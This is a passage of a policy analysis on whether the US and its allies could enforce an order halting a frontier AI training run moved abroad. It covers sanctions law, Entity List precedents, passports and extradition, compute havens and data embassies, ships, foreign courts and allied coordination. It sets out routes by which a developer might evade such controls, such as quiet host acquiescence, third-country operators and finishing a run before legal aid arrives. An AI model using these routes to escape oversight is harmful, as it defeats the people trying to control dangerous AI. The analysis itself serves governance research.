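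Cautious organizations often do more than the law requires. Gordon reports that in March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, briefly refused papers from Chinese companies under US sanctions because its lawyers thought accepting them might be illegal. It reversed the decision after Chinese organizations called for a boycott. A developer under blocking sanctions would probably lose many suppliers and partners in the same way, before anyone had worked out what the rules required.

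Redwood Research suggests that the United States could limit the diplomatic damage in a friendly host country by prosecuting only the company's leaders and denying the company particular services, such as American cloud computing. That might be enough while the developer depended on an American operator. If the developer moved to a local operator, the United States would have to threaten the host country's own companies to cut off its computing, which the narrower approach was meant to avoid.

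### When the target is an American company

The US government imposes blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires a threat that comes at least substantially from outside the United States and covers only property in which a foreigner has some interest. A developer that has moved its registration abroad is a foreign national, so the second condition is easy to meet and the company is easier to sanction than before it left.

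The legal difficulty is greater while the developer is still an American company with a training run abroad. Courts have read the word "interest" broadly. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois. The charity argued that no foreigner had an interest in its property because it was an American corporation and owned the property itself. In 2002 a federal appeals court disagreed, because the charity held the money for the benefit of people abroad. A commercial developer doesn't hold its money in trust for foreigners, but the developer in this hypothetical shares a Gulf data center with foreign partners and may have foreign shareholders. The government could certainly block its dealings with those partners, but would find it harder to justify freezing the bank account used to pay its staff in California.

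The source of the threat could be a bigger problem. If the government is worried about a model that American engineers are building in California, the threat is mostly domestic. Officials would have to argue that it comes from abroad, for example because a foreign state could steal the weights from a poorly guarded site, or because the training run itself is in another country. Judges seldom question a president's judgment that an emergency exists, so this argument would probably succeed for a run in a Persian Gulf country, though it would be much less convincing for one in Texas.

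An American company also has constitutional rights that a foreign company abroad usually lacks. In 2012 another appeals court held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon, and had given the charity too little notice of the reasons. But the court left the freeze in place, so a halted developer could win a similar ruling and still be unable to pay for its chips.

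In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" imports does not include the power to set tariffs. This was the first major case in which the Court limited IEEPA. Redwood Research considers tariffs significantly different from a ban on leaving, because they are taxes rather than absolute restrictions. That distinction seems right for asset freezes, since IEEPA expressly lets the president block property and prohibit transactions but never mentions tariffs.

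A developer could still use the ruling to challenge an order to stop its research. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly when it gives a president a power of great economic and political importance. The developer could argue that stopping a branch of American research is such a power, and that Congress did not grant it in a law about foreign emergencies. The argument would be strongest against an order aimed at work inside the United States. If Congress passed a separate halt statute, most of the argument would no longer apply.

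### Whether weights are informational materials

Congress added IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials", such as books, films and records, in 1988 and widened it in 1994. In 2020, two federal courts relied partly on the exemption to block President Trump's order banning TikTok, ByteDance's video app. They reasoned that the ban would have indirectly cut off the videos and messages that users exchanged. President Biden revoked the order the following year.

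A developer could argue that weights are also information in digital form. Congress left its list of examples open, and a file of numbers resembles a database more than a machine. The government would reply that weights work like software, because a computer runs them to do a job. The Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran already exclude software subject to the EAR from the exemption. They also exclude works that do not fully exist yet, a description that would naturally fit a half-trained model.

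The exemption does not cover material that the government controls for export on national security grounds. BIS made it harder for the government to rely on this exception in November 2026, when it deleted the control list entry for model weights. A letter to one developer might bring its weights back under control, but the exception refers to sections of a 1979 export law that Congress has since repealed, so both sides would have arguments about whether it applies.

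Even if the developer won completely on this question, it might not be able to finish its training run. The exemption would protect the transfer of a file, but the developer also needs chips, electricity and money for salaries. It could try to extend the TikTok rulings by arguing that a freeze on its cloud contract indirectly stops the export of information. But TikTok's users were communicating with one another, whereas no one is receiving information from a model that is still being trained.

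Freezing assets would be less effective against a model whose weights had been published. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments using programs that nobody can alter or switch off. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not block those programs under IEEPA because they were not property, since nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later. The comparison is imperfect because downloaded weights sit on computers that do have owners, but once thousands of people have a copy, freezing any one holder's assets would not remove the model.

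### What listing did to Chinese AI companies

BIS put Zhipu, a leading Chinese model developer, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's research helped modernize China's military. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, replied that the listing would not substantially affect its business. Six months later it released GLM-4.5, one of the strongest open-weight models of its time. It raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and released the much larger GLM-5 the following month. GLM-5.2, the model it advertised as free of borders after the order to Anthropic, came 17 months after Zhipu was put on the Entity List.

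The listing did not stop Zhipu from training, but how much it slowed the company is unclear. Chinese developers that BIS had not listed faced almost the same limits on Nvidia's best chips, so Zhipu's loss from the listing itself may have been small. Zhipu did run short of computing power, and in January 2026 it rationed new subscriptions to its coding service, but fast-growing unlisted companies have had shortages too. The same month, Zhipu released an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei chips.

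Two older cases are similar. In October 2019, BIS listed iFlytek, a speech recognition company, and SenseTime, then best known for face recognition. Both later built large language models, iFlytek with Huawei's chips. In December 2021, the Treasury also barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

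These companies had government support, a large home market, Chinese banks and a domestic chip industry, all of which a fugitive American developer would lack. They also faced milder measures than full blocking sanctions, which would have forbidden Americans to trade with them at all. Their record is therefore good evidence that the Entity List alone would not stop a training run on chips already in place, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to a developer that lost its bank accounts, American staff and cloud provider at once.

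### Charges, passports and arrests

When a company is out of reach, a government can try to pressure the people who run it. China could do so without charging the Manus founders with anything. Gordon notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving the country when they might be subject to an investigation.

American officials have no such general power over citizens, but they can come close to it through passports. A US citizen normally needs a valid passport to leave the country, and the State Department can refuse or revoke one when the person faces a federal arrest warrant for a serious crime. It can also revoke a passport when the holder's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld such a revocation against Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. This second ground fits an engineer who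 is already running a forbidden project abroad better than one who is only preparing to leave.

Taking away a passport can also backfire. The United States revoked Edward Snowden's in June 2013, after he had leaked secret surveillance documents and fled to Hong Kong. He got as far as Moscow, spent more than a month in the airport and then received asylum from Russia. A researcher whose passport is revoked abroad might likewise end up in the country that Washington least wants to have a frontier model. Canceling visas raises a similar problem. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreigners, and canceling their visas would send them abroad, where American police cannot arrest them.

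If a developer had broken export controls or sanctions, prosecutors could charge its leaders. Redwood Research thinks illegally moving the company's intellectual property would be grounds for arresting those involved. Prosecutors can keep a charge secret until the suspect travels. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, as she changed planes in Vancouver. An American court had secretly issued a warrant for her in August, over claims that she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Within days of her arrest, China detained two Canadians. Meng spent almost three years in Vancouver fighting extradition before a deal with prosecutors let her go home, and Huawei kept operating throughout.

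Such an arrest depends on the suspect passing through a country that will cooperate. A founder who knew the risk could stay in the host state, as some operators of offshore gambling sites have done. But the threat of arrest lasts for years, and few researchers want a career that rules out most conferences and visits to their parents. The threat would probably be better at deterring junior staff from joining a fugitive project than at bringing back founders who had already accepted exile.

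Sanctions can also disrupt the life of someone who never travels. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's case against Israeli leaders. He had broken no Dutch or French law, and both governments supported the court. He still lost his accounts with American companies such as Amazon and Airbnb, and had trouble with European banks. However, he kept his job and the court continued to operate.

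## Would another country take the project in?

The sanctioned judge in The Hague could keep working partly because the Dutch government supported his court. A halted developer would need more from a compute haven, meaning a state that offers computing capacity and freedom from another state's AI restrictions. The haven would have to supply electricity, chips, money and legal protection, and its government would have to be willing to resist the developer's home state.

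### Five things a haven needs

For a small project, electricity and money are the easy parts. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, 10,000 of them cost about $65 million for 90 days. They draw roughly 15 megawatts, which many countries could supply. A run on 100,000 chips needs about 150 megawatts, more than the total used by Antigua, which once hosted a thriving online gambling industry.

Staying at the frontier for years takes far more money. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to spend $45 billion over six years on capacity from a single supplier. Canada's national AI strategy commits about C$3.5 billion to the whole field, according to Hogg. High energy costs, scarce capital and regulation have slowed data center construction in Europe, according to Fortune (2026).

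Few countries have both advanced chips and the will to resist the United States. The United States sells its best chips most freely to allies, attaches conditions to sales in the Gulf, and withholds them from the governments that most often defy it. The table gives rough judgments for some possible hosts.

| Possible host | Power and money | Chips | Extradition treaty with the US | Record of resisting Washington |
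|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the EU | Expensive power, limited capital | American | Yes | Protests, but usually cooperates |
| Canada | Plentiful gas, limited capital | American | Yes | Usually cooperates |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Plenty of both | American, under license | No | Accepted conditions to get chips |
| Malaysia | Large sites, mostly foreign money | American | Yes | Little tested |
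| China | Plenty of both | Its own, and smuggled American ones | No | Strong |
| Russia | Plentiful power, money short under sanctions | Few | No | Strong |

China comes closest to having all five. But an American team that moved there would be taking a frontier model to the United States' main rival, which few researchers would want to do. The team would also depend completely on a government that kept the founders of Manus from leaving the country. Most other candidate countries would have to risk their supply of American chips to host the project.

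### Britain's approach to Anthropic

In spring 2026 the British government tried to use Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to get the company to expand in Britain. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its AI. British officials drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a stock listing in both Britain and the US, according to National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The prime minister's office backed the plans, and officials expected to present them to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, during a visit in late May. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Amodei promising a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". One person familiar with the matter called a dual listing "the dream" but thought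 it unlikely.

Anthropic did take office space in London for 800 people, about four times its staff there (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). Britain's offer may have had little influence on that decision, since OpenAI and Google were expanding in London at the same time, and a property developer quoted in the article attributed the rush to talent. By November Anthropic was preparing to list on Nasdaq in New York and had hired a British platform to reach investors in the UK, which is much less than a dual listing (Law360, *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*). The supplier in the $45 billion deal, Nscale, is also a London company, but the capacity is in West Virginia, where American police can reach it.

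After the June order, Downing Street asked Washington to exempt British users, but a source said there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The British government was trying to get access to finished models, and it did not offer to protect Anthropic if the company ignored the order.

### An Austrian letter and Canadian gas

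Austria went further on June 28, when its state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, released a letter asking the European Commission to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how the move would work. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the idea unrealistic, citing Anthropic's patriotism and likely retaliation by President Trump.

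The Commission's response was milder. It complained that export controls should not discriminate (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe would "remain a trusted partner" to the United States (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). Anthropic showed no interest in leaving either. Its representative told a European Parliament hearing in July that the company would keep cooperating with the US government (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

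The Canadian provinces of Alberta and Saskatchewan can offer cheap power and quick permits, but they can't refuse an American extradition request, because the federal government in Ottawa controls foreign policy and extradition. Glubish, Alberta's technology minister, wants to use the province's natural gas to generate electricity for computing and export the resulting AI products by fiber-optic cable. In June he said that companies would start building gigawatt-scale campuses that summer and that the first would be running within 12 to 18 months. Hogg reports that Saskatchewan is getting a 300-megawatt site south of Regina, with room for almost another gigawatt.

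No government is known to have offered shelter to an AI project that the project's home state had ordered to stop. Austria came closest, but its letter concerned an order that had cut off users while leaving Anthropic free to train. No halted frontier developer has asked for shelter either, so nobody knows how a government tempted to accept would answer.

### Data embassies

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law seems to offer shelter. It would give foreign computer systems a status like that of embassies, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. Operators would answer only to their home countries' laws, and the Saudi state could not intrude. Public consultation on the draft ended in May 2025. Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018, and the UAE has made agreements with France and Italy. Estonia pioneered the idea and Monaco copied it,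 both to keep government backups safe in Luxembourg.

This would do more to expose a halted American developer to the order than to shelter it. If the developer's own servers in Riyadh were under American law, the halt order would apply there with Saudi Arabia's consent, and the developer could not argue that the United States was overreaching. Analysts also expected the Saudi law to help the country get American chips, and protecting people from American orders would not help it do that.

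An operator from a third country could change that. Suppose the developer rented servers from a French operator whose site was under French law. France might have no law against the training run, and Saudi Arabia would have promised not to interfere. The United States would then have to persuade France to act or Saudi Arabia to break its promise.

The promise might not be hard to break. Stephen Beard, who arranges property deals for Knight Frank in Dubai, thought the draft was a good advertisement but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" Saudi Arabia has other attractions, including power about 20 percent cheaper than Britain's. In September 2026 it was again appealing to investors, courting AI companies with computing capacity, capital and market access, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

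### What a host would gain and lose

Rent would be a poor reason for a country to take in a halted project. An ordinary customer would probably pay as much as the $65 million from a three-month lease, and a country that lost its next delivery of American chips over the lease would lose far more than it earned. The $65 million is less than 3 percent of the price of the cluster ByteDance reportedly wanted in Malaysia.

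The strategic gain could be much larger. A country with no frontier developer might get early access to a leading model, a share in the company and researchers it could not otherwise hire. If the halt also applied to the developer's American rivals, the host might end up with the best model in the world. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A foreign leader who agreed might accept several years without new chips in exchange for hosting the project.

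Besides losing chips, the host could see American sanctions hit its banks and the company running the data center. A Gulf government would also be quarreling with the country that supplies much of its air defense. It has recent reason to value that defense, since Iranian drones and missiles damaged several Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, according to Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* (2026).

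However, the run might finish long before a ban on new chips did the host much harm, and the US government often changes its chip policy, so it might lift the ban early.

A host government could take the project in without announcing anything. It could let a private operator sign the lease, promise to investigate when the Americans complained, and then investigate slowly. This would give up some of the strategic gain, because a government that claims to know nothing can't openly demand a share of the company. But it would make retaliation harder to justify, and it seems more likely than a public offer of asylum.

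The developer would also have reason to hesitate, because once its people and weights were in the host country, it would have little to bargain with. The host could seize the weights, or hand over the founders in return for a large chip license. The more Washington wanted to stop the project, the more it might offer in exchange for the founders.

### If the host believes the danger is real

So far the host has treated the halt order as an American problem. That might be reasonable if the United States feared cyberattacks on its own hospitals, but it is much less so if the United States feared that developers would lose control of a very capable model, because a loss of control would harm the host too, possibly first.

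Suppose a country would gain $10 billion from hosting the project and values what it would lose in a global catastrophe at $10 trillion. An added one-in-a-thousand risk of that catastrophe would cancel the gain. A government that took such a risk seriously would turn the project away even if the United States made no threats, and might well report the project.

This reasoning assumes that a refusal makes the catastrophe less likely. If the host expects a neighbor to accept the project anyway, refusing hardly reduces the risk and gives the neighbor the benefits. Every possible host can think this way, so each might be willing to take the run even if all of them would prefer that it never happened. An agreement among the few countries with enough chips would help, because each could then expect the others to refuse.

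Believing that the project is dangerous can also make a government want it more. A model powerful enough to frighten the American government is worth having, and a host may trust its own supervision more than a rival's. Governments that fear misuse by others would be more tempted than those that fear losing control of the model themselves.

The home state could therefore get a refusal from a possible host more easily if it shared its test results and the host could repeat the tests. Foreign governments had little reason to accept the June order as a safety measure, because Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute that tests frontier models. A government that has never examined a company's models will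 find it hard to judge whether a halt is justified.

### Would the moratorium bill's export ban deter a haven?

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would restrict chip exports to influence other countries' laws. It would require the commerce secretary to prohibit exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running models at scale, to or within any country without laws "comparable" to those it would impose in the United States. The sponsors say this would stop a global race, according to Sanders's office.

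Under the required laws, a government would have to approve AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. Communities could reject data centers, which could not raise consumers' electricity bills or receive subsidies and would have to create union jobs. The United States has no such laws itself, and the Gulf states' publicly funded projects would clearly not meet the requirements. Nearly every country would lose access to new hardware at first.

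That makes the ban a weak deterrent, because Malaysia would lose its chips under this bill whether or not it took in a halted developer. Having already lost them, it would have less to fear from accepting the project. A country that passed all the required laws could host the project and keep its chips, since nothing in the bill requires it to respect another state's halt order. The required review, like the EU AI Act, would also miss a model that the developer kept to itself.

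The ban might still make escape harder by limiting how much foreign capacity existed when an order came. It would stop the developer from buying a used cluster inside the host country, because it also covers transfers within a country. But it would not stop the developer from renting installed chips.

A clause aimed at havens would instead deny new chips to any country that knowingly let a halted developer train there, and resume supply once the run stopped. Countries still building data centers would then have a clear reason to refuse the developer, although China would have much less to lose.

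Both versions of the bill went to committee after they were introduced, in March in the Senate and in June in the House. The idea of a data center moratorium has some support in both parties, since the Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for one in November, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since introduced a broader bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. People who evaded the ban could face 20 years in prison. Those export controls could target a particular haven, unlike the moratorium bill's blanket rule.

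### Ships and satellites

A developer that found no willing country might put its chips on a ship. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, with a few exceptions such as piracy. The developer could register the ship in Panama or Liberia, but both have agreements that let American officers board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, normally after asking the flag state. The United States could seek similar consent for a floating data center. A ship without a flag would have less protection, because the United States claims the right to board stateless vessels. Closer to land, the coastal state controls its waters out to 12 nautical miles and has jurisdiction over economic installations, such as fixed platforms, out to 200.

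Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit. The treaty also requires states to authorize and supervise their companies' activities in space. A developer could try to register its satellite through a friendly country, but it would still need a rocket, radio frequencies and ground stations, and each would give some government a way to stop the project. Power is another obstacle, because 10,000 H100s need 15 megawatts, about 60 times what the International Space Station's solar panels can produce.

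The moratorium bill does not seem to have been written with ships or satellites in mind. The U.S. Senate text defines an AI data center as buildings and other "stationary items" on a site, which probably excludes both. The export ban covers hardware for any training at scale, but only when it goes to a country without comparable laws or to a person there. Congress would have to specify how the ban applies to chips bound for a ship on the high seas.

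## Would allied governments and courts enforce the order?

If the hypothetical developer resumed its run in Britain, the US government could not get a British court to enforce the halt order. Courts in Britain and most other countries refuse to enforce another country's penal, tax and other public laws, even for a close ally. The British government could still help, but it would have to act under British law.

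### Why a judge would turn the order away

The leading English case, *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), concerned tax. A company registered in Britain had traded in India, sold its business there and gone into liquidation in 1949. The Indian government asked the liquidators to pay the income tax due on the sale, as they would pay any other creditor. The House of Lords rejected the claim. Viscount Simonds said he was "greatly surprised" that anyone thought an English court should hear it, according to AIFTP, an Indian association of tax practitioners. Lord Keith gave one reason for refusing such claims, which was that collecting a foreign government's tax in England would extend that government's sovereign power there.

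In the *Spycatcher* case of 1988, the High Court of Australia extended the rule well beyond tax. Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, had moved to Tasmania and written his memoirs, and the British government sued in Australia to stop their publication. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Real Spycatcher*, the government tried to present its claim as an ordinary private one about Wright's contract and duty of loyalty. The court refused to enforce the claim because Britain was really protecting its interests as a government. Most of the judges thought "governmental interests" described the excluded claims better than "public laws".

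A halt order almost certainly falls under this rule. A government issues it to protect the public and backs it with penalties, so presenting it as a claim for breach of contract would probably fail, as it did for Britain. American judges would have little ground to object, since Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another".

Some judges have found the rule too strict. In *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd*, a New Zealand case about the same memoirs, Sir Robin Cooke thought it would be "anachronistic" for courts to deny themselves the power to protect a friendly state's security. A judge who believed that a training run endangered both countries might agree with him. But the English Court of Appeal still applied the rule in 2006, against the president of Equatorial Guinea, who had sued over a failed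 coup.

### What the Hague Convention leaves out

Countries have agreed to enforce some of each other's court judgments, but not this kind. HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), in force since September 2023, covers civil and commercial matters. It excludes "revenue, customs or administrative matters" and, separately, law enforcement activities. (HCCH is the Hague Conference, which drafts treaties on private law.)

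A government's involvement does not by itself exclude a judgment from the convention, so the home state might sue for breach of contract if the developer had promised in a government contract to stop training on request. A US judgment for that breach would look more commercial, but would still be of little use in an emergency. The convention doesn't count interim measures as judgments, so it wouldn't give a temporary injunction against the training run any effect abroad. A foreign court asked to enforce the contract judgment could wait for any appeal to end, decline to enforce punitive damages, or refuse altogether if the judgment infringed its country's security or sovereignty.

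### Private claims a court would hear

An English judge may take account of a foreign ban without enforcing it. A seller agreed to ship Indian jute bags to a European port, and both sides intended them for resale in South Africa, although India banned exports there. When the seller backed out, the buyer sued and lost. ICLR's *Regazzoni v. K. C. Sethia (1944) Ltd* (1956), a summary of the Court of Appeal's decision, notes that recognizing India's ban did not amount to enforcing its political law. ICLR also reports that the House of Lords reached the same result the next year.

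A British data center operator could use this precedent to get out of a lease. If both sides had planned for the developer to send its weights from California in defiance of the halt order, a judge would probably not make the operator honor the lease or pay damages for breaking it. The argument is weaker if the weights were already in London, because the lease would then require nothing illegal in the United States. The judge would not order the operator to stop serving the developer in either case.

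A company can also enforce its own rights. If a researcher in London resigned and took a copy of the weights, a developer obeying the halt order could sue the researcher for misuse of confidential information. English judges can grant an injunction within hours, without warning the other side, and can order a search for the files. This is probably the fastest court remedy, but it depends on the developer wanting to stop its former employee, and it doesn't help against a developer that is itself evading the order.

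### Evidence, searches and asset freezes

States generally can't enforce their criminal law abroad, so they ask one another for help, formally through mutual legal assistance, as *Mutual Legal Assistance Obligations* (2022) explains. The Home Office's guide for foreign authorities, *Request for Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022), lists witness interviews, bank records, searches and asset freezes as help Britain offers. Britain can help any country, with or without a treaty, and agrees to most requests.

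Britain's help has to serve a criminal investigation or prosecution, or the recovery of criminal proceeds, so a halt order backed only by administrative fines would not qualify. For searches, seizures, orders to produce records and asset freezes, Britain also generally requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, even if the offenses have different names. Training a model after a foreign government has forbidden it is not a crime in Britain, so for these measures American prosecutors would need to show other conduct that is, such as stealing the weights or putting a false name on the lease.

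Even a successful request may not stop a training run. British police might seize servers as evidence or freeze them as property used in a crime, and either step would end the training, but a request for billing records would not. Britain may also refuse a request that it considers politically motivated or harmful to its essential interests.

Getting legal help from another country can also be slow. Without a treaty, a prosecutor's request traditionally goes through a court, a foreign ministry and an embassy before it reaches the other country's judges, and the answer returns by the same route, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Mutual legal assistance (MLA)*. Treaties let officials deal with each other more directly. Even so, a review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for internet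 records. Some estimates of the usual wait are as high as two years.

The Home Office accepts an ongoing crime as a reason to treat a request as urgent, but it promises no deadline. A developer with 20,000 chips ready abroad could finish the last tenth of a very large training run in about three weeks. Police forces can share information much faster without a formal request, and the US-British agreement under the CLOUD Act lets investigators seek some data directly from companies. Those channels could help investigators find the run while both governments work out how to stop it.

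### Extradition

Extradition is even slower, and it transfers a person but leaves the chips where they are. A Canadian official quoted on openparliament.ca called it "a lot more legally cumbersome" than legal assistance, because it requires court proceedings and then a minister's decision. The treaty between the United States and Britain covers only conduct punishable in both countries by a year or more in prison, so dual criminality is an obstacle here too.

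The case of Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive arrested in Vancouver, shows how prosecutors can get around the extradition requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries. She argued that the case was about American sanctions on Iran, and that Canada had no such sanctions. In May 2020 the judge ruled that the alleged conduct was lying to a bank, which is fraud in Canada too. Prosecutors could likewise charge a fugitive researcher with deceiving a data center operator about who the customer was, but not if the researcher had told the operator everything.

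A country can arrest a suspect long before it extradites them. British police can arrest someone wanted by the United States for a serious offense without a warrant from a British court, and the treaty then allows up to 60 days for the full extradition request. If only three or four people knew how to operate the run, arresting them on the first day might interrupt it. Other countries cooperate less. Germany, for example, does not extradite its own citizens to the United States.

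### An order from the ally itself

The ally can avoid all these delays by issuing its own order, which its officers can enforce against the operator the same day. To do this, it must agree that the run is dangerous and have a law that lets it act.

Britain has no statute for stopping a training run, but three existing laws might help:

- The National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers anyone who gains the right to use certain assets, as well as buyers of companies. A lease of dedicated servers might count, though an ordinary cloud subscription might not. Ministers can freeze a deal while they review it. The first deal they blocked, in July 2022, was a license for a Chinese company to use vision technology from the University of Manchester. The act would not cover a developer training on servers it had owned for years.
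- British sanctions law has had an urgent procedure since March 2022. Ministers can freeze the assets of someone whom the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia has already sanctioned, for 56 days at first, before they complete their own case. They would still need a set of sanctions rules that the developer's conduct fitted.
- The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations that ban activities or requisition property for up to 30 days. It requires an emergency that threatens serious damage, and no government used it even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

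In the EU, the AI Act does not cover a training run if the model stays off the market, and EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 members. National governments can act faster, but their orders may not last. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner. American officials had earlier pressed the Dutch about the company's Chinese chief executive, though the minister said he had acted on his own concerns. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, European carmakers ran short of chips, and the minister suspended his order after seven weeks.

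Japan's 2025 law on AI carries no penalties and relies on government guidance. Japanese companies usually follow such guidance, and an operator like Datasection in Osaka would risk its relations with the government if it refused. The government could also use its foreign exchange law to restrict payments from the developer.

The fastest cooperation might come from the Gulf. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the AI company G42 and could probably stop a run in Abu Dhabi without a statute. Malaysia has required exporters of powerful American AI chips to give the government 30 days' notice since July 2025, but that rule doesn't cover how the chips are used.

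### How fast allies have moved before

Allied governments have coordinated similar measures several times since 2022. The table shows how many days each allied measure took to come into effect after either the US chip controls of October 7, 2022, or Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022.

| Allied measure | Took effect | Days |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on dealings with Russia's central bank | February 28, 2022 | 4 |
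| EU removal of seven Russian banks from the Swift payment network | March 12, 2022 | 16 |
| EU ban on Russian crude oil arriving by sea | December 5, 2022 | 284 |
| Japanese controls on chip-making equipment | July 23, 2023 | 289 |
| Dutch controls on chip-making equipment | September 1, 2023 | 329 |

The chip tool controls came slowly even though only three governments had to agree. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023, and each ally then wrote its own rules, which named no target country. Chinese customers took advantage of the delay, and their share of the value of ASML's machine sales rose from 24 percent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML attributed much of this to older orders for less advanced machines. The coordinated controls eventually stopped China from buying ASML's advanced equipment, according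 to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. But Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argued that the United States still had to rally its partners to keep such equipment from China.

The first sanctions over Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine came quickly because officials had spent the winter preparing them and the invasion was plain to see. Washington also gave its allies a reason to join. Its new export rules for Russia covered many foreign-made products but exempted those from countries that adopted similar controls, and more than 30 countries qualified. The United States could do the same here by exempting an ally's data centers from extra license requirements if the ally agreed to use its own legal authority to stop runs that had been ordered to halt.

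Countries that stayed out weakened the sanctions on Russia, since restricted electronics kept reaching it through Turkey, Central Asia, the Gulf and China. The oil ban also took much longer than the bank sanctions, partly because Hungary held out for an exemption for pipeline oil. A halt order would face some of the same problems, because governments could dispute the test results used as evidence of danger, and the developer would need only one country willing to host it.

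Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains that began in December 2025, is the newest forum for such cooperation. Its founding declaration, attached to the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), mentions cooperation "on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. Under this wording, each country keeps its own rules, and the Elcano Royal Institute calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent.

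Pax Silica grew quickly. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, according to a speech by Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg published by the Hudson Institute. The EU signed on June 25, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department presented a second declaration the same day, which favored growth over restrictions on AI. Nearly three dozen countries have signed the second declaration, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*. Because of its preference for growth, that declaration would be an odd basis for a duty to halt AI training.

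A third declaration, signed in San Francisco on November 15, 2026, comes closer. It calls for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposes a working group on the security of what it calls super intelligence, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). It aims to protect technologies that include those whose theft or "illicit transfer" could give an adversary a military advantage. Weights copied abroad in defiance of a halt order might fit that description, but a US developer's open lease of British chips probably would not. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how it will be implemented. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE signed it, but Malaysia, which has the largest known AI site outside the United States, did not.

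### What a standing agreement would contain

Governments could settle most of this in advance. MIRI's draft treaty would do so worldwide, but a narrower agreement between the United States and a few host states would need only four main parts.

The governments would first agree on which halt orders to enforce. An order might qualify if the run exceeded a set amount of compute and tests had shown a listed danger, such as help with biological weapons. An order arising from a dispute over a military contract would not qualify.

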